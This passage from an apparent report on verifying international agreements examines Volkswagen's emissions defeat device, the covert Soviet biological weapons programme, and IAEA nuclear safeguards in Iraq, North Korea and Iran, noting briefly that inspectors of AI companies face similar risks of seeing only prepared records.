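Volkswagen broke an outright ban. The US Clean Air Act prohibits anyone from making, selling or installing a device that defeats a required part of a vehicle's emission controls. Federal rules define these "defeat devices" and prohibit them by name, according to *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations* from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). EPA also has to certify that each model meets emission limits before a company can sell it.

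The limit at issue covered nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. To compare cars fairly, a laboratory has to test each one in the same way. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds without needing to turn the steering wheel. These conditions make a test easy to distinguish from ordinary driving.

Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that detected when a test was under way and turned the emission controls on fully, so the car met the standard. In normal driving the software made the controls less effective, and NOx emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. At that maximum, a car with a limit of 1 gram that emitted 0.9 grams in the laboratory would have emitted 40 on the road, and the official test would have missed almost 98% of its NOx.

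Testing more cars in the laboratory would not have helped. In the earlier example, a clean inspection lowered the estimated chance of cheating from 20% to 9%. But if the software recognises every test, the tests catch no cheats, and the estimate stays at 20% however many tests come back clean.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, measured Volkswagen diesels' emissions on the road. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that they found raised NOx both in older cars, which trapped the gas in the exhaust system, and in newer ones, which broke it down with urea. Because the cars used two different technologies, a fault in one component was a less likely explanation. The results still did not prove cheating, because emission controls can work badly on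 the road for innocent reasons. EPA and California's Air Resources Board (CARB) investigated the discrepancy and uncovered the software.

Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its cars contained a defeat device. On 18 September EPA issued a notice of violation covering four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced that California was sending the company a separate compliance letter and that both agencies had opened investigations. EPA later added larger Audi models and some Porsches to its list of affected vehicles. The deception had lasted seven model years and was detected much sooner than the one in whaling.

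### Evidence the violator did not prepare

In both cases, officials for years saw only what the regulated party had prepared for them. The bureau received edited catch records, and EPA's laboratory received cars that behaved differently in tests than on the road. Even careful officials could be deceived, because the reported catch totals were within the quota and the cars did meet the limit on the rollers. Inspectors inside AI companies could face the same problem if the company chose which records and systems they saw.

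Volkswagen was easier for outsiders to expose than the Soviet whaling fleets because it sold its cars to the public. Researchers could test a car on an ordinary road without the company's help, much as a customs officer could test a match. All cars of a given model ran similar software, so suspicious readings from a few were a reason to examine the rest. A foreigner who saw a Soviet crew kill one protected whale would have learned much less about the other catches, and few foreigners were near enough to see any. Clapham and Ivashchenko's *A Whale of a Deception* describes one fleet that spent two weeks hunting illegally in the north-western Indian Ocean, between Oman and India.

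A regulator can also make its tests harder for cheating software to recognise. A week after its notice to Volkswagen, EPA told manufacturers that it would add evaluations to look for defeat devices, as Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reports. Even occasional surprises can be effective. If each test has a 10% chance of taking a form that the software can't recognise, and a company's cars undergo ten independent tests, the chance that at least one reveals the cheating is 65%. With the prize of 100 and penalty of 50 used earlier, deterring a cheat requires a 67% chance of detection, and an eleventh test would raise the chance to 69%.

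The nearest equivalent to a road test for whaling is a DNA test of whale meat on sale. Ivashchenko and Clapham note that genetic surveys of markets in Japan and South Korea have repeatedly found meat from species that nobody could have caught legally. Norway and Japan set up DNA registers of legally killed whales, which inspectors could use to check meat in shops. Both governments refused to let outsiders oversee the registers or the sampling, and argued that the IWC had no authority over their markets.

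## A ban without inspectors: Soviet biological weapons

Unlike the whaling rules, which required catch records that Soviet whalers falsified, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not require parties to report anything. The Soviet Union could therefore hide a breach largely by keeping quiet. Its diplomats had helped write the convention, and its leaders approved a huge expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme a few months before signing. An anthrax outbreak in 1979 raised suspicions, but other governments learned the scale of the breach only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

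### What the convention forbids

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons. Parties to the 1972 convention also promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep them. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

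ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* explains that the ban covers germs and toxins (poisons made by living things) only in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may grow the same anthrax bacteria, and the convention sets no limit between a few grams, which are easy to justify, and a few tonnes, which are not. It also bans equipment designed to spread germs for hostile purposes. Switzerland reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment this meant. The United States objected that the ban applied to items whose design showed that they could have no other use, or that were intended for that use. The ICRC comments that few items would meet this test.

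A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union had a veto there, so it could block any action on a complaint against it.

### Why negotiators did without inspections

Britain's original proposal for the treaty included on-site verification and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory, so insisting on them would probably have prevented a treaty.

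The United States had little to lose by accepting this. President Nixon had unilaterally ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, and the army destroyed its stocks in 1971–72. American officials thought the weapons were not militarily useful. Germs take days to cause illness, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Since it was giving up the weapons anyway, an unverified promise from other countries seemed better than none.

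A ban needs little monitoring when countries would gain little by cheating, and American officials in effect assumed that every country saw little value in biological weapons. This was a reasonable guess in 1969, when some Soviet commanders also doubted that the weapons were worth having. But genetic engineering soon made the weapons look more valuable, and the convention had no way to respond by increasing the chance of detection.

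### Biopreparat

The Soviet programme began in 1928. It had turned several diseases into weapons, but by the late 1960s it was achieving so little that the military considered closing it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that a top-secret edict of 1971 instead ordered the military to develop modern biotechnology and created an organisation called Biopreparat. Biopreparat answered to the 15th Directorate of the military's General Staff, but to outsiders it appeared to be part of the civilian biotechnology industry, which made medicines, dietary supplements and protein. It managed a secret programme, code-named Ferment, to develop weapons against people. The agriculture ministry ran a separate programme, Ekology, for weapons against animals and crops.

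Biopreparat was one of four main parts of the programme, along with facilities in the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites in all, plus a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. The programme had 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the main history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

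By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents, including the germs that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox, together with the means to deliver them. Its scientists had also genetically engineered some germs, but the stockpiles still consisted of unmodified strains. At least seven or eight factories were on standby to make thousands of tonnes of agents within a year of an order. Keeping factories on standby made the breach easier to hide, because most of the evidence would not exist until a war was near.

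The programme had a higher secrecy classification than nuclear weapons, which were legal. Very few officials had the special clearance for it, and even Biopreparat's managers were not told how the military planned to use their work, though they picked up some details from military colleagues in relaxed moments. The word "biological" never appears in a two-volume study of military strategy for which researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners after the Cold War. This division of knowledge helps explain why the secret lasted. At Grimes's lowest rate of disclosure, the chance of a leak by 1989 would be 98% if all 65,000 people had known the secret from 1972, but 13% if only 2,000 had.

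### Why the Soviet leadership cheated

Explanations of why the Soviet Union broke the ban are partly guesswork. Nobody outside Russia has seen the documents behind the decision. The Defence Ministry's archives are closed, and most of the witnesses came from Biopreparat, whose staff did not take part in high-level decisions.

Zilinskas gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. Soviet biology was far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up and presented genetic engineering as a source of new weapons. He supposedly said that nobody would fund ten medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be invented, but several weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas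 that he cared more about power and funding than about weapons. He found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the old programme and needed a reason to save it. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, took little interest in military detail and left such decisions largely to the Defence Ministry.

The military value is harder to see. Zilinskas suggests that planners wanted to infect Americans who had survived a nuclear war, or to offset China's advantage in numbers. Leitenberg points out that Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and he found no evidence of a germ warhead for long-range missiles. Europe and China are therefore more plausible targets. The Soviet Union also could not use the weapons as a deterrent while it kept them secret.

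Many people in the programme believed that the United States was cheating too. All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had heard this at KGB briefings. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army had encouraged the belief by feeding Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent told the Soviets that the American programme was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA did not learn of the deception until early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

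Accounts differ on how much the deception mattered, even when they share an author. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's suggestion that it may have led to the "massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg wrote that it had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He relied on interviews with former officials and on Central Committee papers that never mention the deception, but those papers date from 1986–92 and are weak evidence of what leaders believed in 1971. Both views could be right if the false reports enlarged one part of a programme that would have existed anyway.

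The scientists believed that the Americans were cheating, but the heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew better. American and foreign journalists had watched the US Army destroy its stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, though he complained that the visit was superficial. If the Soviet leaders had really feared American cheating, they would have had good reason to demand inspections, but they opposed them. The belief seems to have helped recruit scientists and win over sceptical generals more than it drove the decision. Zilinskas also lists the high probability of keeping the programme secret among the reasons for the decision. The convention's weakness therefore made it easier for the leaders to pursue weapons they already wanted.

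### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. A military institute in the city made germs for weapons. American officials suspected that spores had escaped from it, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Their explanation was plausible because anthrax infects livestock, and people can catch it by eating infected meat. The KGB took the hospital records, and some Western scientists accepted the story for years.

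Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had found the Soviet account credible in the 1980s, could investigate in the city only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), he and his colleagues identified 77 patients, of whom at least 66 had died. They interviewed survivors and relatives to map where each patient had lived and worked. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about 4 kilometres from the military institute to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill.

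Contaminated meat from one shop could have caused a cluster of cases, but it is unlikely to have caused cases in a straight line through the city and into the countryside. Tissue samples and notes that local pathologists hid from the KGB also showed the chest damage that inhaled anthrax causes. Together, the map, the wind direction and the autopsies rule out the meat explanation about as firmly as such evidence can.

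These findings do not by themselves prove a breach of the convention. The team estimated that between a few milligrams and about a gram of spores escaped, and a laboratory might hold that much to test a vaccine. The team could trace the spores to the institute, but only insiders could explain why it had them.

The accident also did little to stop the work. The military closed the Sverdlovsk plant but moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Moscow had begun to offer a few more details of the outbreak by about 1990, according to New Paradigms Forum's copy of a US State Department paper, *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, but did not admit the cause until 1992.

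### Two defectors and a private accusation

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Leitenberg dates the defection to late October and Zilinskas to March. Pasechnik told British and American officials that the laboratories were making weapons and that the civilian organisation was a cover. He could explain the purpose of the work, which the Sverdlovsk data could not show.

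In March 1990 the two governments privately asked Moscow to end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991 their leaders, ministers and ambassadors raised it as many as 15 times. Politburo papers show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme, yet he repeatedly denied it to President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher. Leitenberg notes that Soviet officers habitually lied to Gorbachev and that he was losing control of the country. He may have been unable to close the programme even if he had wanted to.

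Gorbachev faced few consequences for his denials. The United States had told the Soviets that it would sign no new strategic arms treaty until they corrected a violation, an illegal radar station at Krasnoyarsk, and they gave way. It set no such condition for the germ programme, and signed the START treaty in July 1991 while the programme was still running. American and British leaders wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification and nuclear arms, and a public accusation could have helped his hardline opponents.

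Ken Alibek, the second-in-command of Biopreparat, defected to the United States in 1992. He wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States had a secret programme until December 1991, when he joined a Soviet delegation to former American weapons sites and saw that they were no longer in use. A visit can therefore reassure a rival as well as expose cheating, but this one came almost 20 years after the health minister's tour and only days before the Soviet Union dissolved.

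### Yeltsin's admission and the closed laboratories

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that the programme had continued until March of that year. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officials in charge, but left them in their posts. After more scientists defected, the United States and Britain concluded that the work was continuing. In September 1992 they got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, in which it agreed to open its military biological sites to visits.

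Teams from the three countries visited some non-military sites. But Russia wanted equal access to American and British facilities, including those of private companies, and the negotiators could not agree on rules for visiting military laboratories. Leitenberg blames the Russian delegation for running the talks "into the ground" between 1993 and 1996, when they ended. Yeltsin had lost interest, despite appeals from President Clinton. Foreign inspectors have never examined Russia's three main military laboratories.

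The civilian laboratories were much easier to open than the military ones, which had a ministry to fund and protect them. The civilian scientists needed money, and the United States and the European Union paid to convert former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to peaceful work, which gave foreigners regular access. Leitenberg reports that these sites then did legitimate work and that almost no weapons technology seems to have spread from them to other countries.

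When Vladimir Putin took power, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission. It has since officially maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. A confession by a new government is strong evidence, but this one did not bind the next government. Without access to the laboratories, nobody could establish whether the programme had ended.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

The Soviet breach and the discovery of Iraq's biological weapons programme persuaded governments to try to add verification to the convention. They began negotiating a protocol in 1995. Its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text of about 200 pages in March 2001. The text would have required parties to declare their biodefence programmes and the laboratories and factories most suitable for weapons work. A new organisation would have made routine visits to declared sites and investigated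 suspected breaches at short notice, including at undeclared sites.

The United States rejected the text in July 2001. American negotiators argued that it would not catch cheats, because a country could hide a weapons programme in an undeclared building or disguise it as vaccine production. They also thought it would endanger commercial and military secrets. In December they proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed.

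The drug companies had real grounds for their fears. An inspector who leaves a biological plant with a few living cells may have the means to make its product, whereas a chemical sample shows only what the product is. A valuable strain can take years to develop. Companies also worried that a false alarm would ruin their reputation, and Russian visits to Pfizer sites under the Trilateral Statement had not reassured them. Supporters of the protocol replied that the text let hosts cover equipment, refuse samples and limit where visitors went, and that private chemical plants already accepted international inspectors. These protections answered much of the objection about secrets, but each one also made it easier to hide a breach. Coe and Vaynman describe this same trade-off between transparency and security.

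Biodefence posed a similar problem, because a government that reveals which germs it is preparing for may also reveal which ones it can't stop. But secret defensive work can look very much like a weapons programme. In September 2001 the New York Times disclosed that American agencies had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment, and planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax to test a vaccine. Officials called all of it defensive. Critics answered that the convention exempts germs held for protection but not bombs, and that the United States would have treated the same projects in Russia as a breach.

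The claim that the protocol could not verify compliance was probably right, if verification means confidence that a party is not cheating. If visits caught 20% of cheats, an estimated 50% chance that a party was cheating would fall only to 44% after a clean result. Supporters, who had not promised certainty, wanted to force a cheat to use undeclared sites or prepare convincing cover stories, and to give other parties a legal right to ask questions. They also complained that American negotiators had weakened the text and then rejected it as weak.

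The Soviet case gives some support to each side. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts had cleaned up and denied everything, but the visitors saw equipment that made little sense in a civilian laboratory, such as chambers for testing explosions. However, they knew where to go because Pasechnik had told them, and the visits did not end the programme. The protocol would probably have made Biopreparat harder to run, but it would have done little to stop a small team in an undeclared building.

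### Accusations without a judge

The United States still accuses Russia of breaking the convention. In its annual compliance reports it used to raise doubts, but since 2021 it has concluded that Russia has an offensive programme. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* describes a finding that Russia, China and North Korea had failed to meet their commitments. The April 2025 compliance report (U.S. State Department, 2025) again has a section on Russia, along with China, North Korea and Iran.

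Most of the evidence is secret, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is. Russia's record and its closed laboratories make the accusation credible, but they do not show what the laboratories do. In a 2012 article, Putin wrote of future weapons based on "genetic" technology, and at a staged meeting his defence minister promised to develop weapons based on new principles. Zilinskas finds it hard to imagine a genetic weapon that would be legal, but these statements are poor evidence that anyone has built one.

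According to *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* (Giordano, 2026), European governments reported in 2026 that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. The convention covers toxins, so using one to murder a prisoner would breach it. But such a murder would not show that Russia had a programme to make toxins for war, because poisoning one person takes only a tiny amount.

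Russia denies having biological weapons and makes accusations of its own. In 2022 it used the convention's complaint procedure to ask the Security Council to investigate American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with it, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. In June 2026 a Russian general claimed that newly published American intelligence confirmed a Ukrainian violation, according to *МО России* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, and the convention still has no inspectors to check either side's claims.

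Governments resumed discussion of verification in a working group set up in December 2022. Compliance and verification are among its seven subjects, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). At its ninth session, in August 2026, delegates made progress on a body to review new science but remained divided over controls on exports of biological materials and technology. They had five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for a conference in 2027. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and equipment and risks that AI makes possible. The parties decide by consensus, so Russia and the United States would each have to accept any inspection system that could be used against them.

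## Inspecting declared sites and finding undeclared ones: nuclear safeguards

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gives outside inspectors regular access to the civilian nuclear plants of almost every country. The inspectors have been good at monitoring the sites that governments declare, so Iraq and Iran did much of their secret work at undeclared sites.

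### The bargain

The NPT recognises five nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. In return it may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes with foreign help, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. A party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

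A non-nuclear party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty has to declare all its nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers admit inspectors only to selected facilities. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the International Atomic Energy Agency's conclusions about them cover only the items under safeguards. Yeni Safak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that the agency spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities in 2025, which averages about ten days per facility.

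Inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because, as Baker explains, getting them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. The later stages are easier to hide because they can take place in a small laboratory, as Allison and Herzog note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025).

### Accounting for plutonium

Inspectors check a plant's nuclear material much as an auditor checks a shop's stock. For each period, usually about a year, they calculate

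material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 250 kg and ends with 545 kg, then 5 kg is unaccounted for. The state may have taken it for a weapon, which the agency calls diversion, or the scales may be slightly wrong, or some may be stuck in the pipes. In 1994 about 70 kg of plutonium dust was stuck to equipment in a Japanese fuel plant, where inspectors could not measure it accurately.

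The agency judges a gap against the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material for which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses in manufacturing. The agency also considers the conversion time, which is how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The amounts and conversion times in the table below are from the IAEA's 2022 glossary of safeguards terms, and the last column gives the agency's traditional goals for detecting a diversion.

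| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium compounds | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

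The conversion times assume that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the other parts of the bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that, under this assumption, detection should take about as long as conversion. That goal is too slow for plutonium metal, because a well-prepared state could finish the plutonium parts weeks before the inspectors returned.

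Accounting works badly in large plants. Suppose a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, about what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate, and the balance has a standard deviation of 1%. That is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have to ignore any gap below about 132 kg. A state that took 8 kg would have a 6% chance of setting off the alarm, compared with 5% if it took nothing. It would have to take about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, before the chance reached 95%.

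Checking the balance every month reduces the error to about 7 kg, and a state that took 8 kg at once would have a 33% chance of setting off the alarm. But if it took the same amount in twelve equal monthly portions, the chance each month would fall back to 6%. Monthly checks would also give a plant from which nothing was taken a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in the year.

Inspectors therefore don't rely on the balance alone. They put seals on containers, so that opening them between visits leaves a trace, and install cameras over storage pools and doorways. They take samples of the material for laboratory analysis, and wipe surfaces with cloths that pick up microscopic particles. A state can counter these methods by tampering with the equipment, borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection, or replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. If two of 200 assemblies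 are dummies and inspectors test 30 at random, they have a 28% chance of finding one. They would have to test 59 to have an even chance. Even so, these inspectors are much harder to deceive than the IWC was, because they make their own measurements and the plant's owner doesn't pay them.

### The buildings next door in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the fuel for its research reactors, and they correctly found that none was missing. They had no routine right to enter other buildings on the site, where Iraqi scientists were developing ways to enrich uranium (raise its share of uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosion). Iraq was also building a secret enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad.

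The secret came out because Iraq lost a war, and the UN Security Council's ceasefire terms in April 1991 gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. A defector described the enrichment work, and American satellites tracked equipment as the Iraqis moved it. In June inspectors arrived at a military base near Fallujah as trucks were leaving with huge magnets used to enrich uranium. Soldiers fired into the air, but the inspectors got photographs. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme the next month, and in September inspectors found documents on bomb design.

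Iraq still concealed its most urgent plan until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Expecting him to talk, Iraqi officials led inspectors to a large collection of documents at his chicken farm and blamed him for hiding them. They also admitted that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had begun a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the inspected reactor fuel and make one bomb. Inspectors checked the fuel in November 1990 and found nothing missing. Iraq meant to remove the uranium between visits, but the bombing in January 1991 stopped the work. Because visits were six months apart, the extraction might have been well advanced before anyone noticed.

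Iraq had worked on its main enrichment method since about 1982, so detection took about nine years. Without the war it would have taken longer. Allison and Herzog point to undeclared sites and foreign procurement as two loopholes. Iraq had bought much of its equipment openly from Western companies, so customs officials in several countries had pieces of evidence that nobody put together.

### The Additional Protocol

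The agency always had the legal authority to look for undeclared material, because a non-nuclear party's agreement covers all its nuclear material, not just what it declares. In practice, inspectors had checked whether declarations were correct but hardly ever whether they were complete. In 1993 the agency began a reform programme to check both, which led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to accept.

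A state under the protocol must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Centrifuges are the fast-spinning machines that most countries now use to enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice. If they are already on a site, they can ask to enter another building there at two hours' notice, which would have let them into the neighboring buildings at Tuwaitha.

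The older agreements allowed "special inspections" of undeclared places, but demanding one amounts to accusing the state. Baker notes that the protocol is politically much easier to use, so the agency investigates suspect sites far more often under it. Many of the tips come from national intelligence services. The agency can also report that all nuclear material in a state that has accepted the protocol remains in peaceful use, which is a stronger conclusion than it can draw about other states. It first did so in 1999.

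In the earlier example of 100 parties, a party that passed inspection still had at least an 11% chance of cheating, because ten parties cheated at undeclared sites. If access under the protocol exposed half of those ten, the chance would fall to about 6%. But the protocol is voluntary, and a state that plans to cheat has good reason to refuse it. Accounting also remains necessary, because without it a state could take material from its declared plants. The IAEA (2014) assured its members that accounting would stay "at the core" of safeguards.

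### The age of North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let the agency begin full inspections until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, obtaining about 90 grams. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant at Yongbyon and sent the samples for analysis.

Plutonium contains an isotope, plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. About 5% of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year, and about 14% after three. The Yongbyon samples had several ages, which meant that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, beginning in 1989. The plutonium also did not match the waste that supposedly came from the same operation.

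The samples proved that the declaration was false but could not show how much plutonium was missing. To find out, inspectors asked to visit two undeclared sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. North Korea said they were military sites and refused. In February 1993 the agency showed its board American satellite photographs of an attempt to disguise one of the sites, and then formally demanded a special inspection. The next month North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

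North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and under a 1994 agreement with the United States it froze its plutonium production while inspectors monitored the freeze. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had caught its false declaration within months of arriving, but detection does not deter a state that can survive the penalty. China was unwilling to support severe sanctions, and a war would have endangered Seoul.

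### Iran's undeclared sites

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 and began secret work on centrifuges in 1985. Its undeclared sites came to light over almost two decades.

| Exposed | Site | How others learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Natanz (enrichment) and Arak (heavy water) | An exiled opposition group announced them |
| 2003 | Kalaye Electric, a centrifuge workshop in Tehran | Exiles named it, and inspectors' samples contained enriched uranium |
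| 2009 | Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain | Western intelligence services found it |
| 2018–20 | Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan | Israeli agents stole documents, and inspectors' samples contained processed uranium |

Building Natanz was not necessarily a breach, because the rule that then applied to Iran normally required a state to describe a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The secret experiments, however, were a clear breach. Iran first denied having enriched any uranium, and it refurbished the Kalaye workshop before letting inspectors take samples there. The inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium, and in October 2003 Iran admitted testing centrifuges at the workshop with uranium gas.

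Iran also agreed in 2003 to report new facilities as soon as it decided to build them, but it stopped applying this rule in 2007. Western intelligence services found the Fordow facility, and Iran notified the agency a few days before their governments announced it in September 2009. Iran argued that its notification was not late. The agency replied that a state can't drop the rule on its own.

In every row of the table, the first lead came from exiles or spies, so any sites they missed may still be secret. Once inspectors knew where to look, their samples were very good evidence, even after Iran had cleaned up. But a few particles of uranium show only that someone handled nuclear material at a place, not that anyone was building a bomb there. Before the war of June 2025, the agency had "no indication" of a systematic weapons programme in Iran, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran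 to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* (2025).

### What inspectors can see since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several places. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and inspectors have never seen the plant and do not know its exact location, according to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*.

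The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. A September agreement on new inspection procedures lasted until 20 November, when Iran cancelled it. Inspectors visited some undamaged sites until the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

Since then, inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) lists 22 declared facilities. Iran's ambassador has said that safe access to the bombed ones is "materially impossible". This may be true of some, but it doesn't explain why inspectors can't visit ten facilities, not counting the three Bushehr units, that the June 2025 strikes did not affect.

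The agency last estimated Iran's stock as of 13 June 2025, at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this. At 60%, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90%, but by a standard calculation, enriching natural uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to enrich it to 90%. The agency estimated that Iran also had 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium in the same chemical form.

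In February 2026 ThePrint reported that the agency and Western governments believed most of the uranium enriched to 60% had survived, much of it in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance but can't show whether the vehicles moved any uranium, and a container of it fits in an ordinary truck. By November 2026 inspectors had gone 17 months without checking material whose diversion they aim to detect within one month. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that they could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted any.

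Efforts to restore inspections have failed so far. Pandey's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected a US–Iranian interim memorandum to reopen the enrichment sites to inspectors. No visits to those sites followed. On 9 September the board voted 23–3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council is unlikely to act because Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any action. The council did impose sanctions after a similar referral in 2006.

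Grossi then proposed returning by "incremental steps". Iran, Russia and China replied that full inspections could resume only after hostilities ended and Iran received credible guarantees against attack, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief added that the agency would first have to condemn the strikes, as Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports. Iran could also leave the NPT, and Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) describes it as at a crossroads.

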